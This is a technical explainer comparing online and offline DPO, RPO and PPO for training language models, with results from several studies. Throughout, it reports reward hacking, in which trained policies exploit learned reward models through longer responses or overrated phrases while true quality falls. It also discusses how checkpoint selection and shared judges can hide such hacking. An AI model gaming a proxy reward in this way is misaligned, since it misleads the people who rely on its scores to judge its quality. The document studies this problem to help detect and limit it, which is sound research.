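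To limit the growth in length on open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on about 470 held-out prompts, using Athene-RM-8B, the same reward model that labelled the training pairs. This can avoid the checkpoints with the longest responses, but it can't detect the reward model's other mistakes, because a policy that exploits them also scores well in selection. It also doesn't change the training, so if every late checkpoint writes overlong responses, the only alternative is an undertrained one.

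If normalising means dividing the score by the length, the choice of checkpoint also depends on the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. If one checkpoint averages a score of 2 with 300 tokens and another averages 3 with 500, the first has the higher score per token. Subtracting 3 from every score changes no preference between responses, but it gives the second checkpoint the higher score per token. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token, instead of dividing by length, would avoid this.

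A less biased reward model is a more direct remedy. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that when a reward model was better at preferring a concise good answer to a verbose bad one, the policy trained with it tended to do better in evaluations that controlled for length.

The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 makes it a fairer test than a raw win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that an offline DPO model gained 4.73 points on the original AlpacaEval but 3.20 on a version designed to control for length, so length explained some, but not all, of the improvement.

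Lanchantin and colleagues accept that their policies may have exploited the reward model through length, but cite the two benchmarks as evidence that the gains are robust. The benchmarks rule out the crudest kind of hacking, in which proxy reward rises while every other measure falls. They are weaker evidence that the policies haven't learned a style that language model judges overrate, because a language model judges both benchmarks. After training on WildChat alone, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval under GPT-4o, compared with 43.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama without this training. But on MATH500, where a checker scores the answers, the smaller model solved 35.0% of the problems and the larger one solved 67.2%.

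## Few rounds or continuous updating: NVIDIA's experiments and the practice of released models

In Meta's experiments, the generator received new weights at least every hundred updates, except in the offline runs. Many teams refresh it far less often. They sample responses to tens of thousands of prompts, train on them for a full pass, and repeat this two or three times. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, compared this approach with continuous sampling. With an accurate judge labelling the responses, three offline rounds produced results close to those of three rounds of online training. With a learned reward model, online training led to reward hacking. Sun and colleagues argue that a few rounds would be safer, but they did not test this with the learned reward model.

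### A loss that aims for the reward gap

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) trains the policy until the implicit rewards of two responses differ by as much as their proxy rewards do. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathbb{D}\big[\,\Delta\hat r\;\big\|\;\eta\,\Delta r\,\big]$$

where $\Delta\hat r$ and $\Delta r$ are the implicit and proxy reward gaps, as before, $\eta$ is a scale factor and $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance. Sun and colleagues use two distances. One is half the squared difference. The other converts both gaps to preference probabilities, $\sigma(\eta\Delta r)$ and $\sigma(\Delta\hat r)$, and takes the KL divergence of the second from the first. Apart from a constant, the KL version with two responses is DPO with soft labels.

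Several familiar losses differ only in the distance and in the gap they aim for.

| Loss | Distance | Target for the implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | KL | Infinite |
| DPO, every label given the same confidence $c$ | KL | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ |
| DPO, soft labels | KL | $\Delta r$ |
| IPO, hard labels | Squared | ½ |
| Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss | Squared | $\Delta r$ |

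IPO's target of ½ is the same as the log-ratio gap of $1/(2\beta)$ given earlier, since the implicit reward is the log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$.

The scale factor $\eta$ changes the end point to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\eta r/\beta}$. With the squared distance, raising $\eta$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. With the KL distance, $\eta$ also sets how far the labels are from 50%, which matters when a reward model's scores lie close together. In NVIDIA's experiments, the supervised 8-billion-parameter model averaged 5.28 on the gold reward, and the best policy trained from it in a single round averaged 5.66. A gap of 0.1 is substantial on that scale, but it gives a label of only 52.5% with $\eta=1$, compared with 95% with $\eta=30$, the highest value the team tried for online training.

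RPO also extends to more than two responses per prompt. The KL version turns the $K$ scaled proxy rewards into probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_K$ with a softmax, does the same with the implicit rewards to get $\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_K$, and raises the log-probability of response $k$ in proportion to $q_k-\hat q_k$. The squared version compares each response with the average of the others, and Sun and colleagues show that on fresh samples it is the same algorithm as RLOO. Their experiments therefore compare a method related to DPO with a policy-gradient method while changing little except the distance measure.

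### What happened when the labels came from a learned reward model

The policies started from Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model. The gold judge was a 340-billion-parameter reward model. For the offline runs, the team sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from the fine-tuned model, scored them with the gold judge, and paired the best response with a random one. The team also used the gold judge for evaluation, because scores on MT-Bench, a common chat benchmark, fluctuated too much to distinguish the methods.

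The online runs sampled four responses per prompt. The gold judge scored them in some runs, and a reward model that the team had trained on the offline dataset scored them in others. The table gives win rates against the supervised model on held-out prompts, according to the gold judge. "RPO" here means the KL version with four responses.

| Method | Labels | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
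|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Gold | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO | Gold | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO | Gold | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO | Gold | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO | Learned | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RLOO | Learned | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With gold labels, online RPO beat its offline version by more than 8 points at both sizes, even though the 70-billion-parameter online runs lasted at most 250 updates and used only 13% of the prompts. With learned labels, the online policies barely improved on the supervised model. The learned reward kept rising during training while the gold reward fell. Even these low win rates overstate the policies' performance, because the team picked each run's best checkpoint by its gold reward.

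RPO and RLOO did almost equally badly with the learned reward model, so the choice between a DPO-like loss and a policy gradient made little difference to the hacking. It did seem to affect stability, since several RLOO runs crashed partway through, whereas every run with the KL version stayed stable. RPO's reward also rose faster, with less drift. One possible reason is that $q_k-\hat q_k$ always lies between −1 and 1, while RLOO's weights grow with the rewards. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs, so the 7-point gap between the two methods under gold labels is uncertain.

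The poor result with learned labels conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that online training against a learned proxy beat offline training. The most likely cause is the reward models. Sun and colleagues say that naively training a reward model on the preference dataset probably isn't enough, and they leave better methods for later work. Using a larger reward model didn't help by itself. The 70-billion-parameter policy was paired with a reward model of the same size and gained even less than the smaller policy, although the team trained the larger reward model with a different loss.

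### Four schedules

Sun and colleagues distinguish four ways to run the same loss:

- Offline RPO trains on responses and scores collected beforehand.
- Online RPO samples and scores new responses at every update, with a fixed reference.
- Iterative offline RPO samples a whole dataset from the current policy, makes that policy the new reference, trains on the dataset as in an offline run, and repeats.
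- Iterative online RPO trains online until the policy stops improving, makes the result the new reference, and repeats.

They ran three rounds of each iterative schedule on the 70-billion-parameter model, with labels from the gold judge. The supervised model is again the baseline for the win rates.

| Round | Offline, LMSYS prompts | Online, LMSYS prompts | Offline, AlpacaEval prompts | Online, AlpacaEval prompts |
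|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

On the LMSYS prompts, which come from the same collection as the training prompts, the lead of almost 10 points for online training had disappeared by the third round, though online training still had a slightly higher average gold reward (6.06 against 5.98). So if the labels are accurate, sampling a new dataset three times gets most of the benefit of sampling at every update. Rounds are also more efficient to run, for the same reason as semi-online training.

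### Why a few rounds might hack less

Sun and colleagues also expect iterative offline training to be much less prone to reward hacking than online training, because it usually has fewer than ten rounds. Their experiments don't test this, because the gold judge labelled every round and a policy can't hack the judge that defines quality in the experiment.

The argument is still plausible. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. During an offline round, the training data is fixed, so the phrase stays at that frequency in the data however likely the policy becomes to produce it. In an online run, as the policy becomes more likely to produce the phrase, it appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced more often. If its frequency doubled every 25 updates, nearly every response would contain it by the end of a 250-update run.

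However, resetting the reference weakens the restraint on the whole run, so three rounds trained to convergence would favour overrated responses more than one online run with the same $\beta$ and a fixed reference. Any protection must come from rounds that stop short of convergence, exploits too rare to appear in the samples, or checks between rounds. Sun and colleagues mention something like these checks when they describe the reference in each round as better quality-controlled than the outcome of a single run with a smaller $\beta$. A team that measures each round's policy with something other than the proxy can discard a bad policy before it becomes the next reference.

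### Older evidence from three rounds

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested DPO in rounds with a 3-billion-parameter policy, prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Offline DPO had all 77,000 gold-labelled comparisons from the start. The version in rounds started with 25,000 and collected the other 52,000 on new responses over three rounds, so both used the same number of labels.

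At any given drift, each round's policies had a higher gold reward than the previous round's. The gold judge labelled the new pairs here too, so the improvement is evidence that fresh data helps but provides little evidence about reward hacking.

The paper's multi-step RSO method is more relevant. It approaches the optimal policy in stages, as described earlier, and labels the new responses with a reward model trained on the offline comparisons.

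| Method | Labels on new responses | Gold reward, familiar kind of prompt | Gold reward, other prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| Offline DPO | – | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO, one stage | Learned proxy | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | Learned proxy | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| DPO in three rounds | Gold | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The staged method with a learned proxy achieved 85% of the gold-labelled rounds' gain over offline DPO, and 93% on the other prompts. Its best policy came from the third stage, so the proxy was still useful by then. Its responses were as long as offline DPO's, so length doesn't explain its gain. The gold-labelled version's responses lengthened from 161 to 243 to 263 over the three rounds, which may account for part of its rising reward.

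Of the results here, Xiong and colleagues' comes closest to testing the claim that a few rounds are safe, and it supports the claim. But the reported scores are the best each method reached, so they wouldn't show a later decline. There was also no continuous run against the same proxy, so we can't tell whether the stages prevented hacking or the proxy was good enough for either schedule.

Swamy and colleagues' single round with a learned reward model also beat offline DPO, but one round isn't always enough. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on real user conversations and used it to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Online DPO gave clear gains, while DPO on pairs sampled once from the starting policy gave almost none. Besides sampling at every update, the online runs had the advantage of choosing the best and worst of eight responses, while the offline runs chose from four.

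### Two rounds and "no consistent evidence" of hacking

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked for reward hacking after two rounds of training with a learned reward model. They started from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter supervised model. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses, scored them and the dataset's preferred response with a Skywork reward model, and kept the highest-scoring one as the new preferred response. They trained on these pairs, then used the resulting policy in the second round both to sample new responses and as the reference.

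The gains were modest, with the second-round policy winning 58.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on the original dataset, as judged by the same reward model that had selected the training responses. Kim and colleagues checked for reward hacking with four standard benchmarks and concluded that there was no consistent evidence of it.

| Policy | MMLU (knowledge) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
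|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original data | 64.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| After one round | 62.9 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| After two rounds | 61.6 | 57.1 | 77.0 | 68.6 |

The scores are less reassuring than that conclusion, because all four were lower after two rounds than for ordinary DPO. IFEval dropped by 7.5 points in the second round alone, and with about 540 prompts in the benchmark, a fall that large is unlikely to be noise. The drop may be due to reward hacking, but further fine-tuning can also erode a model's abilities even with good labels, and the two causes are hard to separate without a gold reward. Still, the reward model scored the second-round policy as better while that policy was getting worse at following precise instructions.

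A toy model in the same paper shows that rounds offer no lasting restraint. The policy is a Gaussian whose mean should match a target, and the reward falls with the squared distance from that target. Kim and colleagues prove that after $t$ rounds with a moving reference, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the starting policy's variance. If $\beta=2\sigma_0^2$, half the error remains after one round, a quarter after three and an eleventh after ten. They assume that the reward is correct, so more rounds are always better. If a faulty proxy had put the target in the wrong place, the policy would approach that place at the same rate.

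### Does a cautious offline start make later hacking worse?

Online training often begins from a policy that has already been through offline DPO. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a high $\beta$ in the offline stage makes reward hacking worse in the online stage, even though it keeps the initial policy near the reference. They trained Qwen3-14B with offline DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each policy online against an ensemble of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of hacking adds up how far the proxy reward exceeds accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It was 31.1 at $\beta=0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta=1$ and 145.8 at $\beta=2.38$.

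This is weak evidence. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The online stage used a policy-gradient method rather than DPO, and its penalty for drift also grew with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in both stages. The online prompts came from the GSM8K test set. The hacking measure is also fragile because it divides by the starting accuracy. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests a starting accuracy of zero.

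The explanation doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied, and that the online stage then exploits this. But the three policies had almost identical entropy (0.81 to 0.82) before online training, and the most conservative one gained entropy during it. The derivation in the paper's appendix also contradicts the proposition it is meant to prove, because it has entropy rising with $\beta$. The question is worth testing with a better experiment, but these results don't justify choosing a lower $\beta$.

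### Online DPO in released models

According to Sun and colleagues, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with offline RPO and a later 70-billion-parameter model with RLOO, while Meta trained Llama 3 in rounds on new preference datasets. They recommend Meta's approach for teams with enough human labellers, and iterative online training for teams with a strong reward model or a checker.

The French company Mistral has released models trained with the continuous version. *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that take speech as well as text, Mini (4.7 billion parameters) and Small (24.3 billion). For each example, the team sampled two responses from the current policy and ranked them with a text-only reward model, which read a transcript in place of the audio. It also ran offline DPO for comparison. A language model judge graded answers to questions about recordings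 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the word error rate measured mistakes in transcribing short English recordings.

| Model | Answers judged helpful | Grade | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, supervised | 83.5% | 3.92 | 6.77% |
| Mini, offline DPO | 84.9% | 3.92 | 6.78% |
| Mini, online DPO | 85.6% | 4.08 | 6.79% |
| Small, supervised | 86.6% | 4.16 | 6.31% |
| Small, offline DPO | 87.3% | 4.19 | 6.32% |
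| Small, online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 | 6.50% |

The differences in helpfulness between online and offline DPO are smaller than the variation when the same answers are judged repeatedly, but the differences in grade are larger. Small, the bigger model, made about 3% more transcription errors after online DPO, so Mistral kept its supervised version as the default and released the online DPO version of Mini. This regression resembles the loss of mathematical ability in Meta's chat runs but is much smaller. In both cases, the reward model may have given little reward for the ability that declined.

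Mistral changed the labels in its next models. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reward model takes a conversation with two candidate responses and predicts which one people would prefer. The loss then weights each response by its probability of being preferred. These soft labels give online DPO a finite target.

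The team also adjusted the reward model's temperature to calibrate those probabilities. For instance, dividing a reward gap of 3 by a temperature of 2 lowers the label from 95% to 82%. In RPO, this is equivalent to setting $\eta$ to ½, so calibration also determines how far the policy should move from the reference. The team also rescaled the loss to make it less sensitive to $\beta$.

The models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly, so the team automatically labelled any such response the loser. Online sampling is well suited to correcting this kind of fault, because a fixed dataset written by other models or people would rarely contain it. The policy could also run tools while generating responses, which improved its tool use. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than supervised training or offline DPO, but gives no figures.

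Online DPO was the last training stage for the reasoning versions of Ministral 3, after supervised training and GRPO. The team removed the policy's reasoning before scoring, so the reward model scored only the final answers. *Ministral 3* shows substantial gains on chat benchmarks for the two larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve significantly on public benchmarks, but Mistral released its online DPO version because it had done better in internal human evaluations.

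In Meta's experiment, chat training after mathematics training wiped out the mathematical gains. Mistral used the same order, and its 14-billion-parameter reasoning model still scored 85% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when allowed 16 attempts per problem. That rules out a collapse like Meta's, but a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed without a score from before the online DPO stage.

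## How to read a comparison between online DPO and online PPO

Published comparisons disagree about whether DPO or PPO is better, largely because they compare different things. The two most often cited in PPO's favour are from the first half of 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO beat DPO in all its experiments on dialogue and programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a smaller advantage across five datasets. Neither paper tests the strict online loop, in which DPO trains on new responses at every update.

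### A counterexample with three responses

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO can produce policies that PPO never would. Their example has three possible responses and a dataset with one comparison, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

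If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss is at its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, so a policy that writes the unlabelled $y_3$ nine times out of ten has the same loss as one that always writes $y_1$. PPO can't produce the first policy, because giving any probability to a response that the reference never writes makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

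The theorem identifies the policies that minimise the loss, but not which of them training finds. If each response had its own adjustable logit, gradient descent on this one pair would raise $y_1$'s logit, lower $y_2$'s by the same amount and leave $y_3$'s unchanged, so DPO would reach the same solution as PPO. Probability moves to $y_3$ only when the responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Xu and colleagues simulated that case with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

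### The same example with online DPO

Suppose DPO now runs online and the proxy wrongly favours $y_3$. Xu and colleagues' slides for the paper show such a reward model, which scores the three responses 1, 0 and 10.

The mistake does no harm when the reference probability of $y_3$ is exactly zero. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so it never generates $y_3$ and the reward model never scores it. Every informative pair compares $y_1$ with $y_2$, and online DPO reaches the same policy as PPO.

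A language model's softmax never gives an exact zero, though. If the reference probability of $y_3$ is a small number $\epsilon$, PPO's target policy makes $y_3$ about $2\epsilon\,e^{9/\beta}$ times as likely as $y_1$. At $\beta=1$, $y_3$ becomes more likely than $y_1$ once $\epsilon$ exceeds about one in 16,000. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL coefficient that Xu and colleagues used for PPO, the threshold is about $4\times10^{-40}$. DPO with soft labels has the same target as PPO, and so the same thresholds, while DPO with hard labels has no threshold.

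So at ordinary settings the KL penalty gives PPO little protection against an error this large. A low probability of sampling the overrated response protects both methods more. If every prompt had an overrated response with a starting probability of one in a million, a run of 131,000 samples would have about a 12% chance of generating one if those probabilities didn't change. But because responses share parameters, training on other responses can make an overrated one more likely before it is ever sampled.

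Fresh sampling can fix the offline failure only if the proxy ranks $y_3$ correctly. If an online stage starts from the policy in the middle row of the table, about 18% of the sampled pairs compare $y_1$ with $y_3$. A proxy that ranks these two correctly would bring the probability of $y_3$ back down, but the proxy with scores of 1, 0 and 10 would train the policy to produce $y_3$ every time.

### The PPO settings that mattered

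Much of Xu and colleagues' paper explains how to make PPO work. They began with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one at a time. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch so that the scale of the rewards doesn't determine the step size. The second raised the batch size to 512. The third replaced the fixed reference with a slowly moving average of the policy's own weights, which, like reference resets, weakens the restraint on the policy's total drift.

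The table shows the effect on dialogue and on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. For dialogue, a separate reward model scored the responses of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The APPS figures are for a 34-billion-parameter policy and count a problem as solved if any of five programs passes the tests. The last row is the paper's version of DPO in rounds.

| Method | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
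|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + averaged reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| DPO in rounds | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

On programming, these settings determine whether PPO or DPO scores higher. Baseline PPO did far worse than DPO in rounds at every level of difficulty, but normalising the advantages was enough to put PPO ahead. On dialogue, even baseline PPO scored higher than DPO in rounds, and the three changes together raised its score by only 0.012.

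### Did DPO in rounds have the same reward model and budget?

On the dialogue task, Xu and colleagues ran DPO in rounds and labeled the responses with a learned reward model, but they don't say whether PPO used the same model. They trained PPO for five epochs and offline DPO for two. They also swept DPO's batch size and reported the best result, but this search was narrower than the one they ran for PPO.

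The direct comparisons on this task are also closer than the reward scores suggest. On 100 queries, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36 times and DPO in rounds 28 times, with 36 ties. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. Human judges preferred PPO in 38% of comparisons and DPO in rounds in 33%.

A second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues preferred the safer response in each pair unless both were safe, in which case they preferred the more helpful one. They also tried removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe. The second step removes every pair in which helpfulness decided the preference. Their appendix gives results for both methods on each version of the data, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing model.

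| Training pairs | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

For Llama 2, the paper's main results compare PPO's figures from the first row with DPO's from the last, so the gap in helpfulness, 1.69 against −2.86, partly reflects different training data. PPO clearly wins on the first two versions of the training data, but DPO is both safer and more helpful on the last. DPO in rounds scored −2.96 for helpfulness, with 99.9% safe responses. A reward model trained only on the safety pairs would produce this combination of low helpfulness and high safety, but the paper doesn't specify which pairs it was trained on.

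On programming, both methods used the same test cases as a nearly perfect labeller, but they trained on different programs. For APPS, the base model wrote five programs per problem for DPO, and where none of them passed, a solution from the dataset became the preferred response. With five tries, the supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved only 3.9% of the hardest test problems, so on such problems nearly every preferred program would have come from the dataset. Such pairs teach the policy to distinguish its own failed programs from code it would seldom write. PPO trained for 16 epochs on programs it generated during training, while DPO stopped after one epoch because its performance was already deteriorating.

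The gap was wider on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2%, DPO in rounds 3.2% and offline DPO none. These results are good evidence against DPO on unfamiliar solutions, but they tell us little about online DPO. In the later mathematics experiments, online DPO trained on its own fresh answers with exact labels, and it roughly matched or slightly beat the policy-gradient methods.

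### PPO against offline DPO on five datasets

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is more careful about data than the other study. For each of five preference datasets, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on the comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons and ran PPO with it, using prompts from the same dataset. They then evaluated the DPO and PPO models on 11 benchmarks.

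| Dataset | Offline DPO, average score | PPO, average score |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset where the two were compared, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, since DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 training datasets.

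This study compares PPO with *offline* DPO, so the two methods differ in both their loss and their sampling. Only PPO trained on fresh responses. For illustration, suppose that fresh responses raise the score by 1.0 point and that PPO's loss lowers it by 0.3 points relative to DPO's. PPO would still score 0.7 points higher, and a reader would wrongly credit its loss. An online DPO run with the same reward model would separate the two effects.

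### What a comparison has to hold equal

If one method learns from better labels, the comparison measures the difference in labels. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the change of labeller accounted for more than half of online DPO's lead over reinforcement learning. Using the same reward model for both methods doesn't fully solve this, because engineers often add penalties to its score. In their chatbot runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues set a reward of −10 for any response that didn't finish within the token limit. The size of that penalty affects PPO's updates, but hard-label DPO uses only the fact that the unfinished response lost to the other one.

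A method trained on prompts similar to those in the test will look like a better algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 58% on the GSM8K mathematics test after training on general prompts. The best run trained on prompts from GSM8K's training set scored 62%. Unlike offline DPO, online DPO can also use unlabelled prompts in this way.

**Samples per prompt.** Extra samples give a method more chances to find a good response, so a reader may credit the loss for a gain that came from sampling. Online DPO often generates more responses than it trains on, so a team has to decide whether to match the number generated or the number used in the update. Giving the policy-gradient method the same selection rule doesn't resolve this, because the rule can hurt that method. In early GSM8K experiments, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that RLOO did worse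 when trained on only its best and worst responses than on all four.

**Drift.** Comparing two policies after the same number of updates can favor the one that drifts faster from the reference policy, so Tang and colleagues compared them at equal drift. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) does the same for several offline versions of DPO, plotting gold win rate against the square root of the KL divergence.

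**Staleness.** If both methods train on old responses, the result shows which one tolerates them better, not which loss works better on fresh data. Testing only standard GRPO can also underrate policy gradients, because their difficulty with old responses may come from the particular version used. Huang and colleagues trace this difficulty to a falling *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an estimate of the same reliability. They kept training stable on responses up to 128 steps old by lowering the learning rate as this number fell and choosing a baseline that minimises the variance. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old data equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming.

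**Tuning effort.** The method that a team knows best usually gets the best settings. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' study, online DPO used mostly PPO's settings for summarisation, and PPO used mostly online DPO's settings for the chatbot. The method using the other's settings did worse both times, although other differences between the tasks could also explain the reversal. A tie under these conditions is more informative than a loss, because the method matched its rival despite a probable disadvantage. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new method with PPO using settings chosen for PPO, and the two performed about equally.

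**Checkpoint selection.** Choosing a checkpoint by proxy reward can favour a policy that exploits the proxy. Choosing by gold reward hides any later decline and uses information that a real project wouldn't have. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the best-looking one will on average appear about 3 points better than it is. This inflation is larger for a method with more runs or checkpoints to choose from.

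**Compute.** Comparing the two methods at an equal number of updates leaves out the extra compute that PPO's value network needs. In the time that synchronous online DPO took to train the chatbot, PPO would have finished only about 42% of its run. Online DPO was also much faster than RLOO on GSM8K, largely because it discarded half of its responses before the update. RLOO has no value network either, so the lack of one doesn't explain all of online DPO's speed.

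**A comparison needs an independent judge.** A judge that shares the proxy reward model's biases will count exploitation of them as improvement. For the chatbot, GPT-4o both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the final policies. Xu and colleagues did better by using GPT-4, people and a reward model kept out of training as judges, although GPT-4 agreed with the people only about 60% of the time. One judge or benchmark is rarely enough. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, longer PPO training kept raising scores on AlpacaEval, which a language model judges, while scores on GSM8K and IFEval fell.

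### Equal steps and equal drift

Two hypothetical runs show how much the basis for comparison can matter. Both use the same proxy reward model, prompts and starting model, but online DPO changes its policy faster than PPO does. A gold judge measures each policy's win rate against the supervised model.

| Updates | Online DPO, KL | Online DPO, gold win rate | PPO, KL | PPO, gold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
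| 100 | 4 | 62% | 1 | 56% |
| 200 | 10 | 70% | 4 | 64% |
| 300 | 20 | 72% | 7 | 70% |
| 400 | 36 | 66% | 10 | 73% |

After 200 updates, online DPO leads by 6 points. After 400, PPO leads by 7 because online DPO has passed its peak. PPO leads by 2 points at a KL of 4 and by 3 points at a KL of 10. PPO's best checkpoint beats online DPO's by 1 point. If a PPO update takes twice as long as an online DPO update, online DPO reaches 70% in the time PPO takes to reach 56%.

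The comparison at equal time is useful to a team with a fixed budget and a trustworthy reward model, while the comparison at equal drift matters more to a team that wants to preserve the starting model's abilities or doubts the reward model on unfamiliar text. Reporting the whole curve serves both teams. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* did this by training each method with a range of KL coefficients and plotting final reward against drift. The two curves were so similar that most of the differences looked like noise, though the plot used the reward model's score rather than gold quality.

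For hard-label online DPO, whose end point doesn't depend on $\beta$, the run length has to vary as well.

Comparing the two methods at equal drift isn't neutral either. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so longer responses increase the total. Online DPO's chatbot answers were 30% longer than PPO's, so with the same drift per token its total drift would also have been 30% higher. Two policies can also have the same KL divergence from the reference when one has made a harmless change of format and the other has learned an exploit.

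### The studies against these controls

The table leaves out compute, because none of these comparisons matched it.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal, or not stated | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue: PPO and DPO in rounds | Base model, prompt dataset | Staleness, tuning, drift; labeller not stated | Separate reward model, GPT-4, people |
| Xu and colleagues, programming: PPO and DPO in rounds | Base model, test cases as labeller | Staleness, source of preferred programs, epochs | Hidden tests |
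| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*: PPO and offline DPO | Starting model, comparisons, prompts | Sampling and loss together, drift | 11 benchmarks |
| Guo and colleagues: online DPO and reinforcement learning | Prompts, source of AI labels | Route from labels to policy, settings, drift | People, Gemini Pro |
| Tang and colleagues: online and offline IPO | Loss, prompts, original comparisons, drift | Accuracy of labels, number of settings tried | Gold model from the proxy's family |
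| Noukhovitch and colleagues, summaries: PPO and online DPO | Proxy, prompts, updates, staleness; drift plotted | Samples per prompt, origin of settings | Gold model |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, chatbot: PPO and online DPO | Proxy, prompts, staleness | Origin of settings, response length | GPT-4o, which also labelled the proxy's data |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO and GRPO | Reward model or checker, prompts, staleness | Responses used per update, drift | Two GPT-4 models, answer checker |
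| Sun and colleagues: online RPO and RLOO | Labeller, prompts, samples per prompt, staleness | Drift | Gold model, which also chose the checkpoints |

### Three questions that need different experiments

To test whether fresh data helps, a team has to keep the loss fixed and change only where the responses come from. Tang and colleagues did this with IPO. They left out PPO because it is designed for on-policy samples and has no obvious offline version. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline and online DPO runs address the same question. Comparing PPO with offline DPO can't show whether fresh data helps, however well the team matches the data, because the loss changes too.

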